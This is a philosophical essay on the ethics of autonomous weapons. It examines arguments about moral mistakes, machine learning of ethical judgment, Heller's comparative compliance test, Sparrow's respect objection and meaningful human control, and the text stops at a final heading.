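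Purves and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make moral mistakes, such as wrongly deciding to fire on the truck even with all the relevant facts. These differ from empirical mistakes, such as taking a stretcher for a mortar tube, and practical ones, such as aiming at the gun with a warhead that also destroys the truck. They think no amount of engineering could give a machine the judgment needed to avoid moral mistakes.

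The distinction is useful, but it fits badly with McDowell's account of virtue. Someone who notices the rifle in the truck and misses the rescue has failed to see what is in front of her, rather than reasoned badly from a full set of facts, and it is unclear whether that mistake is moral or empirical. The argument also does not establish how common moral mistakes would be. The cases a code gets wrong might arise every day or once in ten years, and soldiers make moral mistakes too.

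### Learning without a code

The claim that machines need a moral code is the weaker part of the argument. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that engineers can have a machine derive its own principles from a large set of sample cases. To build a weapon this way, they might collect many thousands of combat scenes and record what experienced officers thought a soldier should do in each. They would show the scenes to a neural network, a program whose answers depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Whenever its answer differed from the officers', a training procedure would adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Eventually its answers would match the officers' most of the time, including, if all went well, on new scenes. The engineers would have written the training procedure but no rule about trucks or wounded men, and they might not know how to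 state one.

People learn in a similar way. Nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face, but children learn to do it, and so do machines. Ethics could likewise be learnable even if it can't be written as rules. Followers of Aristotle should be open to this idea, because he thought that people become virtuous through upbringing and practice. If good judgment comes from experience of cases, a machine that learns from cases is at least using a sensible method.

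Philosophical Disquisitions mentions another route, copying the workings of a human brain in silicon. The copy might have the brain's judgment without anyone stating what that judgment consists of. Purves and colleagues reply that only a small minority expect this to work, and that many philosophers think there are conclusive counterexamples. But the best-known counterexamples concern whether such a copy would understand anything or be conscious, and do not show that it would give different answers from the original.

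A defender of the argument can say that a trained network still follows rules, because after training a finite series of calculations leads from each scene to an answer. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions*, argues that a learning weapon remains bound by its programming, even though several layers of learned behaviour separate its decisions from the people who made it. Bellaby's main concern is that those people remain responsible for what the weapon does. But the same thought could defend the argument about codes, since a finite set of weights cannot capture moral judgment if no finite set of rules does.

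If moral judgment were impossible for anything that a finite set of rules could describe, it would probably be impossible for soldiers too. A soldier's brain is a finite physical system, and as far as anyone knows, a large enough computation could imitate it. Some people believe that brains do something no computation can match, but that is a separate claim, and neither McDowell nor Dancy gives a reason to accept it. They deny that anyone could state principles that settle every case without further judgment, and a list of several billion weights is not a statement of principles.

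The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in the word "rules". If rules are principles that people can state, moral judgment may well be impossible to codify, but a machine can learn without being given such principles. If any finite procedure counts as a set of rules, a machine does need rules, but nobody has shown that moral judgment requires more than a finite procedure.

A better reply is that the network learns patterns in past verdicts, not what makes those verdicts right. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, warns that a system trained to predict people's moral judgments would be "aping" imperfect people at a particular time and place. If the officers were too quick to see young men as fighters, the network would learn to do the same, and its engineers would count this as accuracy. Sparks thinks moral judgment requires the ability to stand back from any goal or theory and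 ask whether acting on it would really be right. A system that only predicts what officers would say lacks this ability, so it can't check whether the officers are wrong.

Schieman has a similar concern about law. A network trained on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn an approximation of the rule that it is always illegal to target civilians intentionally. The approximation might have unstated exceptions, and nobody could tell by examining the weights. For example, if nearly all the rescuers in the training data drove white vehicles, the network could learn to spare white vehicles rather than rescuers. The mistake might go unnoticed until rescuers arrived in a vehicle of another colour.

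Some of this also applies to people. Recruits pick up their instructors' prejudices, and nobody can check a recruit's neurons to see which rule she has learned. But she can tell us why she spared the truck, and long experience of other people gives us a rough idea of how she will apply the lesson next time. We have much less experience of how networks apply what they learn. The rejoinder is therefore a good reason to distrust a weapon trained only on verdicts, but it does not show that no machine could learn to judge, and Sparks sees no reason to think it impossible for a machine to do so. Engineers also no longer have to rely on verdicts alone, because language models learn from text that includes the laws of war and people's arguments about them, although a model that can recite a law may still misapply it.

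For a commander, the most serious problem is that a new case may be unlike anything in the training data. Schieman observes that networks do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases that lie beyond them. In war, the enemy has an incentive to produce cases of the second kind. Once he discovers that the weapon spares trucks carrying wounded men, he may put wounded men in the trucks that carry his shells. The officers may never have judged such a truck. The trick may fool a soldier too, but after seeing it once she can think about what it changes and what she still owes to the wounded men.

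This rejoinder is a serious objection to a weapon that relies on a trained network, but it doesn't establish as general a claim as Purves and colleagues wanted. They admit that they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". The rejoinder depends on how well a network copes with new cases, which varies with how it was built and trained. Schieman, writing after the release of ChatGPT, allows that machines may overcome these difficulties far earlier than anyone could reasonably expect.

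### Choices that no computer can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, claim to have found a limit to machine ethics that no progress in engineering could remove. They describe a kind of choice that always has one clearly right answer and prove that no computer can find that answer in every case, even with all the information.

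In their example, an engineer with a criminal past wrote the software that controls a railway switch. She claims to have reformed, but she may have hidden an instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. She hands over the complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it is malicious.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Suppose a program, Checker, always solved this problem correctly. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if Checker outputs yes and stops if Checker outputs no. Now we run Contrary on its own text. If it stops, Checker had output that it would not,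 and if it runs forever, Checker had output that it would stop. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Englert and colleagues show that the guard's task is at least as hard. For any program and input, someone could write switch software that runs the program for as many steps as the length of the signal it receives, and diverts the train if the program stops within that time. Some signal will then cause a disaster if and only if the program would eventually stop. A guard that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is true even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly. In a military version of the example, drones land on suspicious convoys of self-driving vehicles, inspect the autopilots, and are supposed to use deadly force only if the software is malicious.

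The result refutes the claim that a robot can be guaranteed to do the right thing in every possible situation. But it has little to do with moral judgment. The right action for the guard is already settled for both safe and malicious software. The guard's difficulty is finding out which kind it is dealing with, so detaining an honest engineer would be an empirical mistake. Englert and colleagues also make no claim about human guards, who might do no better with the same source code.

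The proof shows that no single method of establishing safety works for all possible software. It does not show that there is a particular piece of software whose safety nobody can establish, and Englert and colleagues admit that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial. They also recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification, which would help with many of these cases. A guard that demanded such a proof would still detain some honest engineers who couldn't provide one, but it would not release anyone whose software violated the specification.

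Englert and colleagues oppose autonomous weapons and worry that governments will use the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing by one of their weapons as provably unavoidable. This would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows only that any machine given this task must fail in some cases. A government would still have to show that the killing was one of those cases and explain why it had given a machine the task.

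## The view that only the outcome matters

Soldiers and machines will both sometimes kill the wrong people. Some people think the choice between them should depend only on which makes fewer of these mistakes. On this outcome view, the weapon does no wrongful harm when it kills the man carrying shells up the hillside, because killing him is justified and nobody else is hurt.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends a version of this view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He states his test most clearly in a 2025 reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Under this test, a force may use an autonomous weapon only if it can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could in the same combat situation. The test is relational, meaning that it doesn't require the weapon to reach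 any fixed standard.

A weapon can therefore pass the test in one place and fail it in another. Heller thinks machines may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but that doing so in close fighting in dense cities may take decades or never happen. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, so someone who distrusts the manufacturers' promises can still accept the test. Heller writes that he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the weapons never pass.

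Heller thinks the law requires a state to use an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and he argues that a state would break this rule if it sent soldiers when it had a safer weapon available.

Heller complains mainly that objections of principle would keep autonomous weapons out of war even if more civilians died as a result. He cites Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who says one could oppose even a technologically perfect killer robot that obeyed the law of war. Heller admits that he can't refute someone who thinks avoiding death by machine is worth additional mistaken killings. But he says such a person would have to explain to the additional civilian dead why a human decision was worth their lives. Critics also object that AI makes errors of a different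 kind from those of soldiers and ordinary weapons, and Heller responds by asking whether that difference would "matter to a dead civilian".

Some critics would reject fully autonomous weapons even if using them saved lives. Heller lists Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, among those who would approve of the weapons if they complied with the law as well as soldiers do. Heyns did suggest in 2013 that there might be an obligation to use weapons that complied better. But Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if the weapons were clearly better at targeting than humans and could save many lives.

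### Twelve deaths or eight

In a hypothetical case, a commander has to drive enemy fighters out of a town and can send either of two forces of armed drones. The drones are identical, but pilots at a distant base choose every target for one force, and software chooses the targets for the other. Either force would take the town by evening and kill 50 fighters, and neither would put her own troops at risk. The drones' cameras will show 200 civilians. The pilots mistake 6% of civilians for fighters and kill them, so she expects 12 civilian deaths. The software makes the same mistake with 4%, so she expects 8.

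If only the outcome matters, she should use the software. If its error rate were 7%, she would expect 14 civilian deaths and should send the pilots instead.

The townspeople would probably agree. Before the attack, each civilian the drones will see has a 6% chance of dying if the pilots go in and a 4% chance if the software does. All of them, including the eight people the software will kill, therefore have reason to prefer it. The software may kill someone the pilots would have spared, but as far as anyone could tell beforehand, she too had a better chance with the software.

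Someone with a pro tanto objection to autonomous weapons has to decide whether it outweighs the four additional civilian deaths the commander expects if she sends pilots instead. Suppose the objection applies to each killing. The software would kill 58 people, counting fighters and civilians, without acting for the right reasons. If avoiding ten such killings is worth one civilian life, avoiding all 58 is worth 5.8 lives, and the commander should send the pilots. If avoiding twenty is worth one civilian life, avoiding all 58 is worth only 2.9 lives, and she should use the software. The two options are equally good if avoiding 14.5 such killings is worth one life. If the objection instead applies once, to the decision to deploy the weapon, its weight doesn't grow with the number of killings, so it will matter much less in a large war than in a small raid.

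Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that the objection is pro tanto. In a passage Heller quotes, they say that if the weapons could be expected to reduce civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" the objection. That example shows little about whether a difference of four would override it. They don't need to give an exact figure, but if the objection ever outweighs a difference in deaths, there must be some cases in which they would accept additional civilian deaths so that people rather than machines choose the targets. If there are no such cases, the objection matters only when the number of deaths would be the same either way.

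They might point out that most of us already accept more deaths when we say that a surgeon mustn't kill one person to save five patients. But a surgeon who refuses kills nobody, and the five die of their diseases. The commander's forces will kill civilians by mistake whichever option she chooses, and they will probably kill four more if she refuses to use the software. So the usual reason for accepting more deaths, that we mustn't kill to prevent other deaths, gives her little reason to refuse.

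A better reply is that the fighters have a complaint of their own. The software is meant to kill them, while the benefit goes to the civilians. If dying by a machine's choice wrongs a fighter, that benefit doesn't compensate him. But his complaint has to be compared with that of a civilian who dies because the commander sent the pilots. The civilian's complaint is about losing his life, whereas the fighter would have died anyway and objects to how his killers chose him. It seems very hard to put the fighter's complaint first, unless a great many fighters have it or the difference in civilian deaths is tiny.

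### Deaths that the test does not count

Heller calls his argument "unabashedly consequentialist", but his test measures compliance with the law. He assumes that compliance is the best available way to reduce civilian deaths and needless suffering among combatants, though he admits that the law authorises as much violence as it restrains. The law generally allows soldiers to kill uniformed enemies anywhere and at any time. Suppose the pilots would spare ten of the 50 fighters because they find them asleep and can't bring themselves to shoot. The pilots would then kill 52 people in all, and the software 58. The software still passes Heller's test because killing the ten sleeping fighters is lawful, but someone who cares only about outcomes should want to know about those deaths.

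Heller replies that sparing people one may lawfully kill has unintended consequences and is more likely to make war less humane. That could be true if the sleeping men wake up and shell another town. But a claim about consequences needs evidence, and a state could pass his test without providing any.

The test also leaves out the possibility that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars. Heller regards this as the most persuasive objection to them and strengthens it. Critics usually say that a democracy goes to war more readily when its own soldiers are safe. Heller adds that voters dislike killing foreign civilians. He cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, in which people supported military action less when the civilian death toll was higher, even when the civilians belonged to a different religion. A weapon that protects both soldiers and civilians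 therefore removes two reasons for staying at peace. If the lower toll led the commander's government to attack two such towns when it would otherwise have attacked one, it should expect 16 civilian deaths instead of 12.

Heller answers that drones, high-altitude bombers and even sniper rifles have the same effect. He also says a ban would make states acting in self-defence, such as Ukraine, risk soldiers they could have kept safe. These are reasonable objections to banning only autonomous weapons. But if outcomes are what matter, the additional wars these weapons cause are no less bad because other weapons cause wars too. Heller ends the 2023 article by calling the situation a tragedy, because the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to abolish. His test compares soldiers and machines in one combat situation at a time, so it leaves out the wars that better weapons make more likely.

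### Whether the comparison makes sense

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller. In one, Schwarz and Renic, who write on the ethics of war and military technology, argue that people and machines are too different to be judged by the same standards of effectiveness. They argue that the law of war developed around human agents, who are flawed but can understand what it means to take a life. A machine has no concept of the value of life, so in their view it remains outside that institution however accurate it is. They also suspect that comparing people and machines this way favours whatever is easy to count.

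Heller replies that if they reject any comparison, they must oppose the weapons even where using them would save lives. If they only think that machines will always do worse than soldiers, they have accepted the comparison and are predicting its result. He finds signs of both positions in their essay.

Schwarz and Renic could avoid this choice by accepting the comparison but denying that it settles the matter. We can compare how often two police forces arrest the wrong person and still object that one of them tortures suspects. Similarly, Schwarz and Renic can admit that eight deaths are fewer than twelve and still think it matters whether anyone understood the killings. They would then have to either say how much it matters, as anyone with a pro tanto objection must, or refuse to use the weapons whatever the benefit, as Heyns does.

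Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine, and they call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day morally outperform people "an article of faith". To show that machines can recognise uniforms, Heller cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photos of consumer products, including clothes, with 94.78% accuracy. He also cited a detector that could identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic point out that the first figure came from the company's own material and the second from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how well a system would work on a battlefield, where smoke may hide a target and the enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

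Heller agrees that we should be sceptical of corporate claims, but says that critics' faith in people is no better founded. He thinks armies are much more likely to improve their machines than their soldiers, because machines can train on more situations and no exercise can make a soldier fear death as he would in combat. This is a good reason to expect machines to improve relative to soldiers, but not to assume that they will overtake soldiers in any particular kind of fighting. A state still has to show that its weapon is good enough now, not just that such weapons are improving.

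The lawyer Bo (2025) gave the other reply in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapons systems). Bo asks how anyone could compare the errors of AI with those of people when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. States haven't agreed on how many errors are too many, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may not predict its accuracy in a new war. Heller cites psychological experiments and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot, which are relevant but don't measure how often pilots in a town like the commander's would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

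Bo's point is a bigger problem for states that want to pass Heller's test than for the test itself. The burden of proof is on the state, and a state that has never recorded its own soldiers' mistakes can't show that its weapon makes no more mistakes than they do. It would have to start recording them, which might be a good idea anyway. Requiring the weapon to be perfect would be too much to ask. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, where Schwarz is vice-chair and Renic is a member, concedes that a reasonable reading of the rule of distinction can't demand perfection of machines, since people are incapable of it.

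Bo also argues that soldiers and machines increasingly work together, which makes it hard to tell whose error killed someone. The Israeli system Lavender proposes people as targets for humans to approve. According to a press report that Bo quotes, staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. If the target turned out to be a civilian, it would be odd to count the death only against the software or only against the officer.

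This makes the comparison harder, but we can still compare the deaths that result from pilots alone, software alone, and software with an officer checking its choices. Heller says we want people in the loop if we can't trust the weapons and out of it if we can. But an officer who approves nearly everything adds little protection, and one who rejects good advice may make things worse. A state therefore needs figures for the whole arrangement it intends to use, not just the software's accuracy rate.

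Bo's more basic worry, which she takes from Taylor Woodcock, is that asking whether AI can "comply better" with the law treats an algorithm's output as if it were human judgment. Bo argues that distinction and proportionality require people to evaluate a situation in context, not just recognise objects. Heller thinks the law mostly depends on visible signs such as uniforms and raised hands. But if Bo is right that the law requires someone to judge, the commander's software doesn't comply with it, even though it would kill fewer civilians. Heller could then count wrongful deaths directly instead of measuring compliance. He could no longer appeal to the law, but his question about the dead civilian would be just as hard to answer.

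### A war that kills nobody

Madock defends the priority of preventing human suffering in a different way, with his imaginary war between machines in an empty zone. He calls it the "ideal warfare scenario" and compares it to a duel in which each nation sends a champion. His full argument against the right-reasons view has seven steps:

1. Assume that the ideal war takes place.
2. Assume that the right-reasons view is true.
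3. A war without death is permissible.
4. So the ideal war is permissible.
5. The ideal war involves deploying autonomous weapons.
6. According to the right-reasons view, deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, because they can't act for the right reasons.
7. So the ideal war is impermissible.

Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the earlier claims must be false. Madock thinks we should give up the second claim. He expects his opponents to reject the first instead, and replies that such a war is unlikely but logically possible.

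They don't need to reject it. Their requirement covers only the killing of people, so step 6 misstates it. Similarly, a student who permissibly practises on a plastic dummy doesn't refute the rule that surgeons must obtain consent, because the rule doesn't cover dummies. Madock makes the same argument against Sparrow's view that autonomous weapons fail to respect their human enemies, and it fails for the same reason, since there are no human enemies in the zone.

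Madock could put some people back into the war. Suppose the machines kill ten soldiers in a conflict that would otherwise have killed ten thousand. The requirement now applies, but step 3 no longer helps, because people die in this war. Someone with a pro tanto objection can agree that the war is permissible because it saves so many lives, while someone who thinks the objection is decisive will say that it is impermissible. That may be hard to believe, but Madock would need an argument against it other than that a war without any deaths would be fine.

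Step 3 isn't obviously true either. If a country used robots to seize its neighbour's farmland without hurting anyone, it would still do wrong. Madock avoids such cases by stipulating that the war isn't unjust and doesn't bring a tyrant to power. But then the war is permissible partly because of those stipulations, so we can't conclude that only death and suffering make wars wrong.

Madock also supports the outcome view less than he may seem to. He says he isn't arguing for the actual use of autonomous weapons, and he wants philosophers to search harder for what makes deploying them wrong. He even accepts that his paper could be read as an argument that a human decision-maker must always be behind their lethal use.

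### Luck and hatred

Right results reached by luck or for vile reasons are a problem for the outcome view. Suppose one of the commander's pilots gets bored, stops looking at his screen and fires at random, but happens to kill only fighters. Most of us would still want him removed at once. The outcome view can explain this if we judge acts by the results we should expect, since firing at random into a town is likely to kill civilians.

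The unease is harder to explain when a method is reliable by accident. Suppose the software has learned to pick out fighters by their boots, because nearly all the fighters in this town bought theirs from the same shop. Nobody on the commander's side knows this, and the software kills only 4% of the civilians it sees. We would worry about what it will do in the next town, and the outcome view can explain that worry. But suppose the commander will use the software only today, and nobody will change his boots today. It still seems troubling that the software selects men to kill because of their boots, even though there is a good reason to kill them. On the outcome view nothing is wrong with these killings, so anyone still troubled has to find another explanation.

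Hatred raises a similar problem. Suppose a commander must choose between two pilots who are equally accurate and will remain so. One dislikes killing, while the other enjoys killing people from this region and keeps a tally. On the outcome view, she has no reason to prefer either pilot, and if the second were expected to kill even one civilian fewer, she should send him. As with the Racist Soldier, defenders of the view can say that we are judging the man and not his act. They can add that it is useful for us to find hatred repellent even in the rare case where it does no harm. These explanations of our reaction are sensible, but they imply that it gives the commander no reason to prefer the first pilot in this case, and many people would think she has one.

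Heller himself seems drawn to this thought. He argues that some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine, and counts it as an advantage that, in the words of the lawyer Jens David Ohlin, a machine would kill "dispassionately and without illegitimate motivations" such as racial or religious discrimination. But the victim dies either way, and Heller also points out that someone killed from a distance can't tell whether a person or a machine fired. If it is still better for the victim not to be killed out of hatred, something matters besides the outcome.

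## The view that human judgment acts through the weapon

When a soldier shoots someone out of hatred, we object to the soldier's hatred, because the rifle has no reasons of its own. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons are no different. The weapon on the hillside had no reason for killing the man with the shells, but the commander who activated it had one, which was to save the town. If killing requires someone who acts for the right reasons, perhaps she is that person.

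### Agent or instrument

Michael Robillard argues for this view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He thinks Sparrow's argument and the right-reasons argument both rely on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Sparrow had argued that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", because it would be unfair to blame the programmers, the commanders or the machine for what the machine does.

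Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, presents a dilemma about whether an autonomous weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, one that can guide itself by moral reasons and evidence, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. If it is, then it is responsible for its actions in proportion to its autonomy, as a soldier would be, but switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction.

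Robillard thinks the weapon is probably not an agent, and suggests that we assess it as we would a social institution. Suppose a ministry decides who gets a pension by having clerks apply a fixed procedure. If it replaces the clerks with software that applies the same procedure, we should still blame the procedure's designers for any injustice in it. Robillard says it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers carry out the procedure. This seems to overlook that a clerk who sees that the procedure is about to leave a widow destitute can take her file to a supervisor.

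If Robillard is right, the right-reasons argument fails because the weapon makes no decisions, and we should assess the reasons of its designers and deployers instead.

But someone can be responsible for a death without having had a reason to cause it. A man who drives too fast through a village and kills a child is responsible for her death, though he never decided to kill her. A police officer who releases a dog at three fleeing robbers is responsible for the bite, though she didn't choose which of them the dog would bite. Robillard's dilemma may establish who is to blame, but it doesn't show that anyone judged that the man the weapon killed should die.

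A supporter of Robillard can say that the officer had the same good reason to stop each of the three robbers, so she had a reason to stop the one the dog caught. This is plausible because she could see all of them, but it is less plausible for the programmers of autonomous weapons. Alex Leveringhaus, who opposes these weapons, nevertheless sees them in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) as carrying out targeting decisions made by their programmers. Those programmers may have finished their work years before the war, knowing nothing about the town or the gun. They could have had reasons to attack certain types of people in certain types of situation, but not to attack anyone in that valley.

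### Whether the machine comes between them

Sparrow bases his objection about respect on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat even enemies in war as persons. What we do to an enemy, Nagel wrote, "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier can meet this requirement while killing a man if she recognises what makes him a combatant, and therefore that he might have had a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, Sparrow says, this relation between persons is missing, and in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the man should live or die.

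Sparrow sees the difficulty with this. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it is odd to say that the robot does the killing. We might equally call it a tool an officer uses to try to kill somebody, though she doesn't know whom. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away rarely knows who is there either. Someone who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because that depends on who later steps on it. If people who use these weapons can stand in Nagel's relation to the people they kill, it isn't clear why someone who launches an autonomous weapon can't.

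Sparrow replies that the more advocates praise the weapon for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that it connects the killer and the killed directly enough. Even if the weapon is not a full moral agent, it may have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of agency, to interfere with the "transmission" of the officer's intention. He concedes that some of the weapons now being designed will probably have no agency at all and so arguably do transmit their users' intentions.

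It is unclear why a little agency in the weapon should interfere with the officer's intention, since even a human agent's free choice often doesn't interfere in this way. If a gang leader tells a hired killer to shoot any one of three witnesses, the leader is guilty of murdering whichever witness the killer picks. The killer is a full moral agent and chose the victim himself, but that doesn't cancel the leader's intention. Sparrow could rightly say that the leader showed no respect for the witness, but the leader had no justification for killing any of the three, whereas the officer may have an excellent justification for killing any of the soldiers her weapon might find.

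If the weapon is only a means of killing, Sparrow's objection depends on what using the weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as contempt is partly a matter of convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, which he interprets as showing that most people think such killing treats the victims like vermin. Defenders of the weapons object that the victim dies the same way whether the missile comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, her weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it carries.

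Sparrow admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty banning them. Jenkins and Purves disagree in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), arguing that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and so can't matter morally.

The survey is also weaker evidence than Sparrow needs. People may have been hostile because they expected robots to shoot the wrong people, not because they thought using robots showed contempt. To find out which, we would have to ask them about a robot that never shoots the wrong people. An insult that depends on convention, such as spitting in someone's face, can still be real. But if people got used to these weapons, as they have got used to bombing from the air, this objection might disappear, whereas nobody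 would say that the objection to killing civilians might disappear if people got used to it.

### Tracking and tracing

Even if a deployer's judgment can act through a weapon, launching it doesn't guarantee that her judgment controls what it does. Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that having a person present isn't enough, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is part of the process but controls very little.

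Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. According to this theory, people are responsible for an act only if it comes from a reasons-responsive process, one that can recognise reasons for and against the act and change what they do accordingly. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, because his phobia prevents that reason from affecting what he does. The process must also be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

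The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, we ask what the system would have done in different circumstances, for example whether it would have detected children at the target and held its fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photos by the snow behind the wolves.

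This condition helps explain why the software that picked out fighters by their boots was troubling. It may consistently produce good results, but its choice of targets doesn't depend on the commander's reason for killing them. She wants to kill these men because they are fighting, but the software would still have killed one who had stopped fighting and kept his boots on.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She needn't be in control at the moment of the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

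The tracing condition requires at least one person to have all the relevant understanding. Suppose the programmers know that their software often mistakes camera tripods for weapons, but think that deciding when to use it is up to the army. The commander accepts responsibility for using it, but believes it almost never makes mistakes. Nobody then satisfies the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is a real responsibility gap. Robillard would presumably say that the programmers should have warned the commander, or that she should have asked. He may be right, but her reasons for launching the weapon would still rest on a false belief about what it does.

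On this account, the weapon doesn't need to respond to reasons by itself. It doesn't have to understand why children matter, provided that people who do understand have designed and used it so that the presence of children stops the attack. Nor do those people have to approve each strike just before it happens, which some critics demand. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing robots would fail the tracking condition if they initiated attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They thought future weapons might satisfy both conditions if armies restricted them to suitable operations.

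But meaningful human control doesn't make an attack right. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the law of war because she wants to attack unlawfully. The weapon does what she wants, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as under her control, but we still have to assess her reasons separately. Their definition also leaves open whose reasons the system must track, and the programmers, the commander and the legislators may want different things. Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the concept remains vague and contested in law.

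### Forty minutes after launch

Suppose enemy mortar teams are shelling a captain's battalion from a wood three kilometres across. Her cause is just. She launches a loitering munition and sets it to search the wood for an hour and attack anyone carrying or firing a mortar. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Forty minutes after launch, the munition finds a man carrying a mortar tube along a path and kills him.

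The captain judged before launch that the mortar teams were legitimate targets and that stopping them justified killing them. She also judged that there were few civilians in the wood, that the software could tell a mortar from a drainpipe well enough, and that none of this was likely to change within an hour.

But nobody judged whether this man belonged to a mortar team, whether he was trying to surrender, or whether killing him would still protect anyone. Perhaps he had deserted at 2:15 and was taking the tube to a scrap dealer. The law might still have allowed the attack, but the captain's reason for it would no longer have applied to him. A soldier watching the path might have noticed that he was alone, had no shells and was walking away from the front, though she might also have missed all this and shot him.

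Commanders have long made decisions that kill people they know nothing about. The captain could have tried to stop the mortars in several other ways.

| Method | What the captain chooses | What determines who dies | Who can reconsider afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | A place and a time | Who is there when the shell lands | Nobody, but the shell lands within a minute or two |
| Loitering munition | A type of target, an area and an hour | What the software detects | Nobody, unless she can watch and call it off |
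| Minefield | A place | Who steps on a mine, perhaps years later | Nobody, unless someone clears the mines |
| Order to a sergeant | A type of target, an area and an hour | What the sergeant sees and decides | The sergeant, or the captain by radio |

If she fires artillery into the wood without an observer, nobody judges the individual victims either. The autonomous munition's strikes may fit her reasons more closely, because a shell would kill a woodcutter standing where she aimed it, while the munition would probably not strike him. But the shell lands so soon after she decides to fire that her information has little time to go out of date.

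A minefield is worse in both respects, because mines don't distinguish between soldiers and woodcutters and can remain dangerous long after the war. But this comparison is a poor defence of the munition, because many people object to mines for these same reasons. Sparrow notes that comparing mines with autonomous weapons may make us less comfortable with mines rather than more comfortable with the new weapons.

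The order to the sergeant is the most revealing comparison, because the captain gives him the same instructions she gave the munition and knows just as little about whom he will kill. Few people would object to that order, so there is nothing wrong with choosing a type of target and leaving the particular person to someone else. The critics' objection must be that she left the choice to something that couldn't judge. Skerker and colleagues would add that she can't pass her permission to kill to a machine. If the deserter drops the tube and sits down in tears, the sergeant can wonder what is going on, even though nobody gave him a rule about tears. The munition can respond only to differences that its designers or its training covered.

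How much this matters depends on how much is left to judge after launch. If the wood is empty apart from the mortar teams and the munition searches for five minutes, the captain's judgment covers nearly everything a conscientious soldier would have considered. If it searches a city for a month, her judgment covers very little. So even with the same weapon, how fully an attack meets the requirement that someone act for the right reasons depends on the target, the area and the time she allows.

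Deciding in advance may also have advantages. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that knowing in advance how a machine will behave can change what other people do. If enemy soldiers know that the munition attacks anyone with a mortar, some may leave their mortars behind. Francis and Karhu also argue that not knowing who will benefit and who will suffer can justify a programming choice that nobody could justify once the machine acts. This might help the captain defend her decision to people living near the wood, if the munition lowered the risk to each of them. It doesn't help her defend it to the deserter, because what she didn't know about him was a reason to spare him.

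### When nobody breaks a duty

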